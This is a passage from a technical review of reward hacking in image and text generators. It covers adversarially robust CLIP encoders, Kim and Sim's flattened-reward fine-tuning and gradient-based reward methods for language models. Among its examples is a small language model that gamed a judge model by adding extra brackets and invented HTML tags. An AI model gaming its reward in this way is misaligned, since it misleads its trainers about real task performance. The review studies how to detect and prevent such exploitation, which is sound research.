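Without augmentation, the ordinary guide did no better than chance when measured with ViT-H/14, and the robust one did much better. But augmentation helped the ordinary guide more than adversarial training did on all three measures. Whether adversarial training adds anything on top of augmentation depends on the evaluation model. It gained two drawings out of 100 when measured with ViT-H/14, and 21 with ConvNeXt.

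Augmentation is therefore the obvious alternative to a robust reward model. It needs no retraining, but every generator update takes more compute because the reward model has to score several copies of the image. Comparing a robust reward model only with an ordinary one without augmentation would probably exaggerate the benefit of robustness. Augmentation also has a foreseeable weakness, since a faint texture spread evenly over the whole image would survive cropping.

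Other substitutes that take little compute restrict the form of the picture. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) makes pictures from networks such as CLIP without training a generator. It builds the change to a picture as a sum of layers, from 8 by 8 pixels up to full resolution, and shifts the picture during optimization. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) adopts this method because adjusting pixels freely can produce adversarial patterns instead of real visual content. These measures don't always remove the problem. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) guides a diffusion model with CLIP using random crops and colour changes, and still mentions noise that CLIP introduces into the output.

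CLIPAG gave a smaller gain in VQGAN+CLIP, which searches for the input that makes a pretrained generator produce the image that best matches a text. Over 100 captions, the average match between image and caption, measured by ViT-H/14, was 34.3 with CLIPAG as the guide and 33.4 with ordinary CLIP. This set-up resembles reward-gradient fine-tuning more than CLIPDraw does, because the gradient has to pass through the generator. The generator probably filters out some of the bad patterns by itself.

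### Pictures without a generator

Ganz and Elad also made pictures without a generator. They started from blurry coloured blobs and changed the pixels over 1,000 steps to raise CLIPAG's score for how well the picture matched a caption, again with augmentation. On captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the pictures had an FID of 42.3, compared with 12.2 for GLIDE, a text-to-image diffusion model. The result is impressive because CLIPAG wasn't trained to generate images and has about 150 million parameters, compared with about 6 billion for GLIDE, but its pictures are much less realistic.

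Some of the failures look like overoptimization. CLIPAG often led to cartoonish pictures, and the version based on ConvNeXt produced much more saturated colours. In a few cases it wrote words from the caption into the picture, such as "fiesta" or "tower". Written words can make a picture match its caption better even if the picture doesn't show what the caption describes. Letters, like the blue sky in Santurkar and colleagues' horse classifier, are too large a change for adversarial training at a small radius to rule out.

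Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, treat CLIPAG's need for augmentation as a sign that its gradients alone are not informative enough to make realistic pictures. They therefore add a second kind of training example, made by starting from random pixels and following the model's own gradient towards a caption for 50 steps. Training lowers the caption's match with this generated picture and raises its match with the real photograph. The method is called "energy-based" because it treats a good match as low energy, and low energy as high probability. Adversarial training continues, so the model learns from both small changes to real photographs and complete fakes that it currently scores too highly.

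Adversarial training alone, with the same ConvNeXt network and settings, gave an FID of 82.0 on MS-COCO, which augmentation reduced to 47.6. With the added examples, the FID was 26.7 without any augmentation. In a short test, the added examples without adversarial training produced nothing meaningful, while adversarial training alone produced meaningful but unrealistic content. Adversarial training thus seems necessary but far from sufficient when the optimization can change the whole picture.

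The augmented CLIPAG pictures had the higher match score, 33.4 against 31.7, even though their FID was much worse. Ganz and Elad explain this by saying that augmentation can produce unrealistic pictures that fit the text very closely. A researcher who looked only at the match score would have chosen the wrong method.

They also tested the energy-based CLIP as a scoring model, which is the job a reward model does. The task was to score pictures that a program had edited to fit a text, the same pictures before editing, and pure noise. An attack changed each pixel value by up to 2/255 to lower the scores of the edited pictures and raise the others:

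| Picture | Ordinary CLIP | Ordinary CLIP, attacked | Energy-based CLIP | Energy-based CLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited to fit the text | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Unedited | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

After the attack, ordinary CLIP scored noise well above a correctly edited picture, while the energy-based version kept all three in the right order. The order must also hold for larger changes, and some evidence suggests it does. When Ganz and Elad blended increasing amounts of noise into edited pictures, the energy-based score fell steadily, while ordinary CLIP's score rose at first.

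Even after the new training, the model produced similar pictures for the same caption. It was also poor at placing objects relative to each other, a weakness it inherited from CLIP. On a benchmark for pictures with several objects and attributes, the largest version averaged 0.400 against 0.368 for Stable Diffusion 2, but on spatial relations it scored 0.084 against 0.134. A robust reward model would likewise start with the weaknesses of the network that its developers build on.

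### Robust encoders that could replace CLIP

Developers of a reward model would not have to begin adversarial training from scratch, because robust versions of CLIP's image encoder already exist. One way to make them, called FARE, needs neither labels nor captions. It trains a new encoder $\phi$ so that even the worst altered picture gets nearly the same vector as the original encoder gives the unaltered one:

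$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi_{\text{original}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The new encoder's vectors stay close to the old one's, so it can replace the old encoder in an existing system. Another method, TeCoA, adversarially trains CLIP to classify ImageNet photographs, which makes it more robust but less useful for other tasks.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested both methods on human judgements of similarity from the NIGHTS collection, in which people chose which of two pictures was more like a reference picture. An ordinary CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, agreed with them 85.1% of the time, and the FARE version 91.1%. When an attack changed the reference by up to 4/255 per pixel value, agreement fell to 0% for the ordinary encoder and 71.8%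 for the robust one. Agreement on unattacked pictures rose for every encoder they tested, although adversarial training normally lowers accuracy. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that carry no meaning for people.

Croce and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoders on NIGHTS with LoRA, without using attacks in training. The ordinary ViT-B/32 caught up with the robust one on unattacked pictures (94.8% against 95.3%), but under attack it scored 0.5% while the robust one scored 80.8%. The robustness survived ordinary fine-tuning on human choices and even increased. If this carried over to preferences, developers could build a robust reward model by training a robust encoder on comparison data in the usual way. It might not carry over, since Croce and colleagues consider NIGHTS fairly easy and suspect that a few robust features are enough for it, while choosing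 the better of two good pictures may take finer distinctions.

They also generated pictures by adjusting a noisy grey image to better match a text. Without augmentation, ordinary CLIP mostly produced noise, while the robust encoders produced recognizable subjects. With augmentation, ordinary CLIP could make meaningful pictures too, but the robust encoders' pictures looked clearly better. The researchers judged this by eye and left using robust encoders to guide generators or assess image quality for future work.

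The approach works for larger encoders too. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applied FARE to ViT-H/14 with a radius of 2/255. The encoder's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 77.2% to 76.8%, while its accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 48.4%. A larger encoder, ViT-g/14, lost four points of ordinary accuracy, perhaps because they trained it on smaller batches. They also made text encoders robust to changed letters, which matters less for reward-gradient fine-tuning because the generator cannot change the prompt.

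More recently, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trained on attacked web images paired with their original texts, which is closer to how CLIP itself was trained, and achieved better robustness than earlier methods. Even so, across 14 datasets, a ViT-B/16 encoder averaged 56.1% accuracy without an attack and 33.6% under a strong attack of only 1/255. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning makes the encoder much less sensitive to subtle pixel variations, which may be a sign of the excessive robustness that Srinivas and colleagues described.

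### From guidance to fine-tuning

Guidance doesn't change the generator's weights, so the guide can influence each picture only for a fixed number of steps at a chosen strength. In reward-gradient fine-tuning, thousands of updates build on one another, so even a slight error in the gradient can accumulate until it affects every picture. *DiT-Air* (2025), for instance, reports fine-tuning all of a generator's weights on HPSv2. HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor images, and training had to be stopped early. A robust model that improves single pictures as a guide might still fail as a reward over thousands of updates.

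The experiments that optimize pixels directly differ from fine-tuning in the opposite way, because they have no generator to keep the picture realistic. Ordinary CLIP fails almost immediately in these experiments, whereas fine-tuning on an ordinary reward model improves pictures at first. The jump from 1% to 32% in CLIPDraw therefore probably overstates how much a robust reward model would help. The smaller differences in the classifier-guidance and VQGAN+CLIP experiments may better indicate the gain early in training, before the generator has changed much.

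The guides also scored how well images matched classes or captions, not how much people preferred them. The NIGHTS judgements do come from people, but they record which of two images looks more like a reference image, not whether either image is good.

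## Robust and flattened rewards in the fine-tuning of image generators

To test the idea directly, researchers would adversarially train a reward model on people's choices between images, fine-tune a generator using its gradient, and compare the result with fine-tuning on an ordinary reward model. No one appears to have published such an experiment as of December 2026. The closest test is Kim and Sim's, which leaves the reward model unchanged but evaluates its gradient at a different point.

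### The missing experiment

A few studies resemble the missing experiment but differ from it in an important way. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) uses an "adversarial reward", a reward model that keeps learning to tell reference images from generated ones, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator and a detector of its fakes train against each other. The paper's method involves no worst-case perturbations, and its generator learns by policy-gradient training.

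*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses random noise and colour changes instead of adversarial training, and adds separate rewards to catch known exploits. Some of these rewards check a single image, for example for unrequested garbled text, which some reward models encourage. Others compare the image with one that the untuned generator made for the same prompt, because gradual drift is hard to recognize from one image.

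*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports that adversarially trained reward models reduced reward hacking in text generators. Nobody has run the same experiment on image generators, perhaps partly because of the cost. The robust CLIP encoders that Croce and colleagues tested would provide a starting point.

Abud, Lavrushkin and colleagues (2024), in *IQA-Adapter*, tested ordinary scorers in a similar role. They guided SDXL, a larger successor to the first Stable Diffusion models, by adjusting the image along the gradient of a quality-rating network's score at each of 35 sampling steps. That score rose, but the scores from other quality models generally did not. Under strong guidance, the images also developed visible patterns that depended on the scorer. TRES and HYPER-IQA produced grids, while TOPIQ and DBCNN produced patterns concentrated in small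 regions.

The same researchers then used quality scores without their gradients. They scored about 3 million images, trained small extra layers to steer the generator toward a requested score, and requested scores at the 99th percentile. Quality scores rose by 7 to 9% on average, and the score used in training rose only slightly more than the others. In a study with 1,017 participants, people preferred these images in 60% of pairs and the untuned generator's in 32%.

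This supports the suspicion that following a scorer's gradient is itself harmful. But the second method also has a milder goal, since it imitates high-scoring images instead of searching for the highest score. At very strong settings, even this method produced over-stylized images that most of the scorers rated highly. Abud and colleagues warn that backpropagating through a scorer during generation or training can exploit it, and they call adversarially robust scorers an important subject for future research.

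### The lowest reward nearby

Kim and Sim start from the hypothesis that a reward model is most reliable where its score changes slowly around an image, and least reliable where the score is steep. They therefore replace the reward with a flattened reward, the lowest reward within a small distance $\rho$ of the image:

$$\tilde r(x,c)=\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho} r(x+\delta,c)$$

An image now earns a high score only if all the images very close to it do too. Finding the exact minimum would take a search such as PGD at every update. Kim and Sim approximate it with a single step against the input gradient:

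$$\delta=-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x,c)}{\|\nabla_x r(x,c)\|_2}$$

They do the same to the generator's weights, with a separate radius $\rho_w$:

$$\epsilon=-\rho_w\,\frac{\nabla_\theta r}{\|\nabla_\theta r\|_2}$$

The second step comes from sharpness-aware minimization, the method that Crawford and colleagues tried on classifiers. The combined objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{c,x_T}\Big[r\big(x_0(x_T,c;\theta+\epsilon)+\delta,\;c\big)\Big].$$

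One update goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and some starting noise, generate an image and score it.
2. Compute the input gradient and, from it, the image change $\delta$.
3. Carry the gradient back to the generator's weights and compute the weight change $\epsilon$.
4. Generate the image again from the same noise with the weights $\theta+\epsilon$, add $\delta$, and score the result.
5. Compute the gradient of this second score, treating $\epsilon$ as a constant, and use it to update the original weights $\theta$.

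The procedure works with any method that backpropagates the reward, and Kim and Sim added it to DRaFT, AlignProp, ReFL and DRTune. Each update takes about twice the usual computation, because the generator and the reward model run forwards and backwards twice.

### How flattening changes the gradient

For a small change $\delta$, the score is approximately $r(x)+\nabla_x r(x)\cdot\delta$. The dot product is smallest when $\delta$ points directly against the gradient and has the full length $\rho$, and its value is then $-\rho\,\|\nabla_x r\|_2$. To first order, the flattened reward is therefore

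$$\tilde r(x)\approx r(x)-\rho\,\|\nabla_x r(x)\|_2,$$

the ordinary reward minus a penalty for steepness. The generator follows the gradient of this expression:

$$\nabla_x\tilde r(x)\approx\nabla_x r(x)-\rho\,H(x)\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|_2}$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the input gradient changes with the image. Evaluating the ordinary gradient at $x+\delta$ instead of $x$ gives the same result to first order, so the algorithm does not need to compute $H$.

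Flattening can therefore help only where the reward is curved. Suppose the surrounding images score 0, an exploit forms a peak 3 points high that extends only 0.005 in each direction, and a genuine improvement forms a hill 2 points high that falls away by 2 points per unit of distance. An ordinary search for the highest score ends on the narrow peak. With a radius of 0.01, every point on that peak has a zero-scoring point within reach, so its flattened reward is 0, while the top of the hill only drops from 2 to 1.98. (The first-order formula misses the very top of a smooth peak, where the gradient is zero. The algorithm does better, because its step has length $\rho$ however small the gradient is.)

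Because the linear reward model in the earlier example has no curvature, flattening lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the gradient unchanged, so the faint patterns that adversarial training removed would keep their full influence. Kim and Sim's results therefore test one possible benefit of a robust reward model, fewer narrow peaks, but provide little evidence about the other, less reliance on faint features.

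Kim and Sim suggest averaging the reward over random noise as an alternative, but this has the same limit. *Flat-Consensus Diffusion for Robust Data Reshaping under Noisy Evaluator* (2026) uses such an average to guide a diffusion model. Its justification applies to errors that behave like random noise, but not to a systematic bias in the reward.

### Sharpness as a warning sign

Kim and Sim measure sharpness as the average drop in score after one step against the gradient:

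$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\big[r(x)-r(x+\delta)\big]\approx\rho\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|\nabla_x r(x)\|_2$$

For Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned with DRaFT, sharpness was negatively correlated with two held-out reward models, PickScore (−0.802) and ImageReward (−0.669). If the relationships are linear, sharpness accounts for about 64% of the variation in PickScore and 45% in ImageReward.

The correlations are strong, but they do not establish that steepness caused the lower scores. Sharpness and held-out scores may both change during training for separate reasons. Sharpness also depends on the scale of the reward, so doubling every score doubles the sharpness without changing which images score highest. Sharpness could serve as a warning sign during a run with one reward model, but if it were lower for a robust reward model than for an ordinary one, that alone would not show that the robust model is harder to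 exploit.

There is independent evidence from text generators. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that true preference changes by at most $L$ points per unit of distance between two answers. Two answers no more than $d$ apart can then truly differ by at most $Ld$ points. If the reward model puts them more than $K$ points apart, and $K$ exceeds $Ld$, at least part of that gap is an error. When a share $P$ of the generator's pairs are like this, the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

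$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(Ld)\big)^2\,P.$$

With $K=2$, $Ld=0.5$ and $P=10\%$, the excess is at least 0.013. This bound is weak, but it shows that steepness beyond what people's preferences allow always means error. The rest of the argument links steepness in the answers to steepness in the generator's weights. It assumes that outputs vary continuously, which suits images better than text.

In one of their experiments, a small language model learned to solve school mathematics problems, with a larger model as the judge. Although the judge could see the correct answers, the small model raised its score by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. As it began to do this, the gradient of the training objective with respect to its weights grew. Penalizing the squared length of that gradient gave a final accuracy of 41.0%, compared with 24.2% for a Kullback–Leibler penalty and 20.7% for no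 penalty. The gradient penalty is closely related to Kim and Sim's weight change, which to first order subtracts $\rho_w\|\nabla_\theta r\|_2$ from the reward.

Ackermann and colleagues also studied a summarization model, using a gold reward model to supply the true preferences. They repeatedly reset the reference point of the Kullback–Leibler penalty. After each reset, the gradient's length jumped and then declined, and the trained reward model's loss on the generator's current summaries fell during that decline. Lower sharpness thus went with a more accurate reward model even in policy-gradient training, which does not use the input gradient.

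They warn, however, that a reward model can be flat in regions where its scores are wrong. A penalty on steepness would push the generator towards those regions, and measuring the gradient's length would not reveal the error. They did not observe this in their experiments. For images, colour saturation seems a plausible case, since the score could climb only gently as colours get stronger.

### Results on four generators

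Kim and Sim used HPSv2 as the training reward and set both radii to 0.01. The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2's test prompts. HPSv2.1 is a version of the training reward, and the other two rewards are held out.

| Reward and method | No change | Image change only | Weight change only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HPSv2.1 (untuned generator: 23.57)** | | | | |
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 27.30 | 27.83 | 28.28 |
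| AlignProp | 25.12 | 30.98 | 31.56 | 32.02 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.67 | 35.77 | 35.81 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.09 | 34.81 | 35.57 |
| **PickScore (untuned generator: 20.55)** | | | | |
| DRaFT | 20.67 | 20.82 | 20.78 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 20.35 | 21.22 | 21.43 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 21.96 | 22.01 | 22.01 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 21.91 | 21.83 | 21.83 | 21.92 |
| **ImageReward (untuned generator: −0.069)** | | | | |
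| DRaFT | 0.126 | 0.182 | 0.157 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 0.032 | 0.453 | 0.511 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.932 |
| DRTune | 0.842 | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.903 |

Using both changes gave the best result in every row. The gains were large for AlignProp and small for ReFL and DRTune, which were already by far the strongest methods. Kim and Sim write that each change by itself improved all three rewards, but for DRTune either change alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83.

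They also tested ReFL and DRTune on three larger generators, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux.1-dev:

| Generator and reward | Untuned | ReFL | ReFL, flattened | DRTune | DRTune, flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, HPSv2.1 | 28.92 | 31.21 | 32.66 | 32.36 | 33.74 |
| SDXL, PickScore | 22.56 | 22.66 | 23.08 | 22.78 | 22.94 |
| SDXL, ImageReward | 0.921 | 1.039 | 1.111 | 1.095 | 1.208 |
| SD3, HPSv2.1 | 30.48 | 31.22 | 31.43 | 31.31 | 31.86 |
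| SD3, PickScore | 22.40 | 22.37 | 22.41 | 22.33 | 22.41 |
| SD3, ImageReward | 1.123 | 1.151 | 1.168 | 1.162 | 1.212 |
| Flux, HPSv2.1 | 29.76 | 30.16 | 30.32 | 29.99 | 30.25 |
| Flux, PickScore | 22.51 | 22.57 | 22.64 | 22.59 | 22.67 |
| Flux, ImageReward | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.961 |

The flattened version did better in every comparison, and this consistency across generator architectures is the best evidence in its favour. The advantage also held when the training reward combined HPSv2 with PickScore, or with PickScore and the aesthetic predictor. ImageReward, the only held-out reward left in those runs, rose by 0.010 to 0.076.

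Seventeen people compared images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 with and without flattening. They preferred the flattened version's visual quality in 57.2 to 65.4% of comparisons, and its fit to the prompt in 56.9 to 67.9%. Kim and Sim treat this only as supporting evidence, because the study was too small for firm conclusions.

Some of the published numbers are wrong. DRTune's ImageReward with flattening on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 1.452 in the main results but 0.903 in the ablation and the text. The lower figure is almost certainly right. DRTune started at 0.842, and adding 0.061 gives 0.903 while adding 0.61 gives 1.452, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point. The corresponding figure for ReFL is 0.903 in one place and 0.932 in another. The gains printed beside the Stable Diffusion 3 results for HPSv2.1 and ImageReward repeat those for SDXL. For DRTune, the printed gain in HPSv2.1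 is 1.38, but the scores differ by only 0.55. Flattening still scores higher after these corrections, but by less than the printed gains suggest.

### Did flattening prevent overoptimization?

The unmodified methods showed little overoptimization for flattening to prevent. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, unmodified ReFL raised PickScore from 20.55 to 21.96 and ImageReward from −0.069 to 0.794, and unmodified DRTune did about as well. By these measures, both methods were still improving the images when training stopped. AlignProp lowered PickScore, and DRaFT lowered it from 21.02 to 20.96 on a second set of prompts, DrawBench. Kim and Sim describe both drops as mild reward hacking, but ImageReward rose in both cases. On Stable Diffusion 3, the unmodified methods lowered PickScore by 0.03 to 0.07, and flattening brought it back to just above the untuned generator's score. A proper test would continue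 the unmodified runs until the held-out scores clearly fell, then check whether flattening delays or prevents the fall.

With flattening, the training reward rose too, by about 7 points on HPSv2.1 for AlignProp. If flattening mainly blocked exploits, the generator would lose false gains, so its training reward should typically fall or stay the same while its held-out rewards improved. Without flattening, AlignProp had barely improved on the untuned generator, and DRaFT had not done much better. AlignProp and a DRaFT variant both scored far higher in Wu and colleagues' comparison, which used a different set-up, so Kim and Sim's versions were probably undertrained or unstable, and flattening may simply have helped them learn.

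For the two stronger methods, we can divide the gain in PickScore over the untuned generator by the gain in HPSv2.1, the training reward. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, flattening changed this ratio from 0.124 to 0.129 for ReFL and from 0.120 to 0.114 for DRTune. Both scores rose a little more with flattening, in roughly the same proportion as without it. The ratio is a crude measure, because returns may diminish as scores rise, but it gives no sign that flattening increased the PickScore gain per point of training reward.

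Extra computation might account for some of the gain. Kim and Sim kept the number of updates the same, but a flattened update takes about twice as much computation. They do not report results for the unmodified methods with twice as many updates.

The weight change may help for another reason. In *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) study diffusion models trained without a reward. They find that models whose loss changes little when their weights change accumulate fewer errors over the sampling steps and lose less quality when their weights are stored at lower precision. A weight change that favours such models could therefore improve the images even with a perfect reward model. For three of the four methods in the ablation, the weight change raised HPSv2.1 more than the image change did.

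This matters because only the image change resembles a robust reward model. The weight change also affects sharpness in the image, because the gradient that reaches the weights has already passed through the input gradient. But it does so only in directions in which the generator can change its images. An experiment could separate the two effects by applying the weight change to a generator trained on an objective that can't be exploited.

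### How small the image change is

Taken literally, the formula for $\delta$ changes the image very little. An $L_2$ length of 0.01 spread evenly over the 786,432 values of a 512 by 512 colour image changes each value by about 0.00001, roughly 1/350 of the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. CLIPAG's training radius corresponds to about 0.004 per value. If the reward model ran in 16-bit arithmetic, as many do, rounding would erase most of Kim and Sim's change.

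Researchers who defend image-quality models do consider short $L_2$ changes. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) protects such a model with randomized smoothing and tests it against attacks of length 0.06 and 0.36. Even the shorter attack is six times as long as Kim and Sim's change, and the attacker gets 1,000 gradient steps to find the best direction.

The image change by itself raised AlignProp's HPSv2.1 score from 25.12 to 30.98, which is hard to explain given how small the change was. The AlignProp run may have been so unstable that almost any disturbance would have altered its result. The code may also apply the radius on a different scale. If 0.01 meant the typical change to each pixel value, the total length of the change would be 8.9, nearly 900 times as long, and the method would be comparable to ordinary adversarial training. Kim and Sim do not appear to have released their code, so the scale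 remains uncertain.

Their own test of different radii does not settle it. They ran DRTune on Stable Diffusion 3 with only the image change:

| Image radius | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 31.31 | 22.33 | 1.162 |
| 0.001 | 31.29 | 22.39 | 1.185 |
| 0.01 | 31.50 | 22.40 | 1.196 |
| 0.1 | 31.20 | 22.25 | 1.171 |

Kim and Sim think the small differences show that the method tolerates a poor choice of radius. But a larger radius should remove wider peaks, so if narrow peaks were the main problem, varying the radius a hundredfold should make some difference. Kim and Sim don't report how much results vary between repeated runs, and several of the differences may be due to chance. In the corresponding test of the weight radius, the best run scored 32.01 on HPSv2.1, higher than the 31.86 reported for the complete method.

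### Drift and loss of variety

Steepness is one explanation for reward hacking. *MIRA* (2025) proposes another, drift, in which the generated images as a group move away from those the original generator would make. Its method raises the reward by adjusting the starting noise, without changing the generator's weights, and penalizes drift directly. People preferred its images to those of DNO, a similar method, in 80.3% of comparisons. Drift and steepness could both contribute, since a reward model may well be steeper on images unlike those in its training data.

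Kim and Sim measured drift as the statistical distance between the tuned generator's images and the original's. With flattening, one such distance, FID, fell from 76.4 to 48.7 for ReFL but rose from 88.8 to 92.9 for DRTune. A second, KID, changed in the same directions, although without flattening DRTune had drifted less than ReFL by KID and more by FID. DRTune's held-out scores improved despite the extra drift, so reduced drift cannot be the general reason flattening helps.

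Kim and Sim did not directly measure whether the generator still produces varied images for the same prompt. Flattening the reward probably does not preserve this variety, because the collapse described in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* occurs no matter which reward an unrestrained generator maximizes.

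## Robust reward models for text generators

Researchers have run a text counterpart of the experiment that is missing for image generators. They adversarially trained reward models and tuned language models on them, and the results were slightly better or stayed good for longer. However, they used policy-gradient training, which relies only on the reward model's scores. Their studies therefore test a robust reward model against a generator that learns by trial and error, but not against one that follows the reward model's gradient. They probably chose this method because the gradient can't pass through words as it does through pixels.

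### Why the gradient stops at a word

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a raw score $\ell_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary, turns these scores into probabilities $q_k$ with the softmax function, and draws one token according to these probabilities. The reward model looks up each drawn token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and computes the answer's score from these embeddings.

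Everything after the lookup is differentiable, so the reward model has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, but the random draw prevents that gradient from reaching the generator's weights. Suppose a small change in the weights raises the probability of the word "good" from 0.62 to 0.63. With the same random number, the draw will almost always give the same word as before, so the reward won't change. Occasionally the word will change and the reward will jump. The derivative of the reward with respect to the weights is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

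The average reward over all possible answers changes smoothly with the weights, but nobody can compute it exactly because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{288}$ different 64-token answers. Policy-gradient training estimates the gradient of this average from a handful of sampled answers. The estimate is correct on average but varies a lot between batches, so some researchers have looked for ways to use the reward model's own gradient.

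### Soft embeddings and straight-through estimates

The simplest way is to skip the draw. Instead of one token's embedding $E_k$, the reward model receives the average of all the embeddings, weighted by probability:

$$e_{\text{soft}} = \sum_k q_k\, E_k$$

This soft embedding changes smoothly with the generator's weights, so the gradient can pass through it. But the reward model was trained only on the embeddings of real tokens. If the generator gives "hot" and "cold" a probability of one half each, the soft embedding is midway between their embeddings and may not represent any word. The reward model can score it higher than either word.

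Gumbel-softmax keeps some of the randomness of the draw. It adds random noise $g_k$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each raw score. Picking the token with the highest noisy score would be exactly equivalent to an ordinary draw. Gumbel-softmax replaces that choice with a smooth version:

$$\tilde y_k = \frac{e^{(\ell_k+g_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\ell_j+g_j)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the result is to a single token. If two tokens have noisy scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.62 and 0.38 at a temperature of 2, and 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.5. Lower temperatures give the reward model more realistic inputs but make the gradient more erratic. *Coupling Models for One-Step Discrete Generation* (2026) describes a similar trade-off: plain soft probabilities have gradients that vary little, but they don't match the final discrete text,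 while Gumbel-based methods match it better but are noisier.

A straight-through estimate gives the reward model a real token and pretends otherwise when computing the gradient. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) describes it as backpropagating through the sampling step as if that step had been the identity function. In symbols, the reward model receives

$$y = y_{\text{hard}} + \tilde y - \mathrm{sg}(\tilde y),$$

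where $y_{\text{hard}}$ has a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all others, and $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a quantity that the gradient calculation treats as a constant. The last two terms cancel, so the score is that of real text, while the gradient flows through $\tilde y$. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (2024), which tunes generators of DNA and protein sequences, found that this improved performance, because the inputs were more like those the reward model had been trained on.

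The gradient still only approximates the effect of swapping one token for another. It measures how the score would change if a token's embedding moved slightly, but the replacement token's embedding may be far away. The perturbation radius also has no obvious equivalent in text, because slightly changing every embedding usually gives something that no text could produce, while an image with every pixel slightly changed is still an image.

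### Language models trained with a reward's gradient

In *GRADE*, Nel (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone, by backpropagating a reward through the generated text. The reward came from a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled reviews, so it measured sentiment rather than human preference between answers. After 250 updates, the average reward on new prompts was 0.763 with Gumbel-softmax and a straight-through estimate, compared with 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO, which are both policy-gradient methods. Gumbel-softmax without the straight-through step reached 0.590, and its gradients sometimes exploded.

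Nel tested the models on new prompts but with the same classifier, so the results can't show whether they overoptimized it. The best-scoring model may have done so, since it also moved furthest from the original, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 10 to 12, while REINFORCE stayed close to zero. Its higher score could reflect better reviews or text that the classifier overrates. A second classifier or a few human readers could have told these apart.

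Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, did use a separate judge. They worked with diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. At each step, their method adjusts the probabilities for the remaining blanks along the reward model's gradient. The reward model receives a mixture of the soft embedding and the embedding of a drawn token:

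$$e = (1-w)\,e_{\text{soft}} + w\,e_{\text{hard}}, \qquad w = \frac{H(q)}{\log K}$$

Here $H(q)$ is the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how uncertain the generator is about the token, and $K$ is the vocabulary size. The soft embedding is close to a real token and safe to use when the generator is nearly certain. It may be far from any token when the generator is very uncertain, so the method then relies more on the drawn token. The weighting is imperfect because, with $\log K$ at about 11, an even split between two words gives a $w$ of only 0.06, and the reward model receives almost exactly the midpoint between their embeddings.

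Guidance raised the reward much more clearly than it raised the judge's rating. On one set of prompts, the reward for the best of four answers rose from 2.99 to 3.91 with guidance, while the judge's average rating rose from 4.15 to 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 5. On another set, the reward rose from 5.11 to 5.70 and the rating from 4.02 to 4.04. The reward and the rating use different scales, so these figures don't measure how much of the reward gain was false, but they show little sign of a large improvement in quality.

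Tejaswi and colleagues also varied the number of gradient steps taken each time the generator filled in a blank. They report that the judge's rating collapsed beyond four steps and interpret this as overoptimization, but the drops were small. With their smallest reward model, a fifth step raised the reward on one set of prompts from 4.62 to 4.67 and lowered the rating from 4.07 to 3.99. With a larger reward model, the fifth step lowered both the reward and the rating, which suggests unstable optimization rather than exploitation of the reward model.

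They then trained the generator to imitate its own guided answers. The reward model's gradient shapes these training examples but doesn't pass into the generator's weights. In the best case, the reward ended 0.90 points higher than with a policy-gradient method after the same number of updates. Computing the gradients took extra time, and the new method was faster overall in only one of four settings. The training curves plot only the reward used in training, so they can't show whether the extra reward reflects a real improvement.

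A more cautious use of the gradient is to let it suggest changes and then check them. Renard, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training*, estimate the effect of replacing the token at position $j$ with another token $v$:

$$r(y_{j\to v}) \approx r(y) + \nabla_{e_j} r(y)\cdot\big(E_v - E_{y_j}\big)$$

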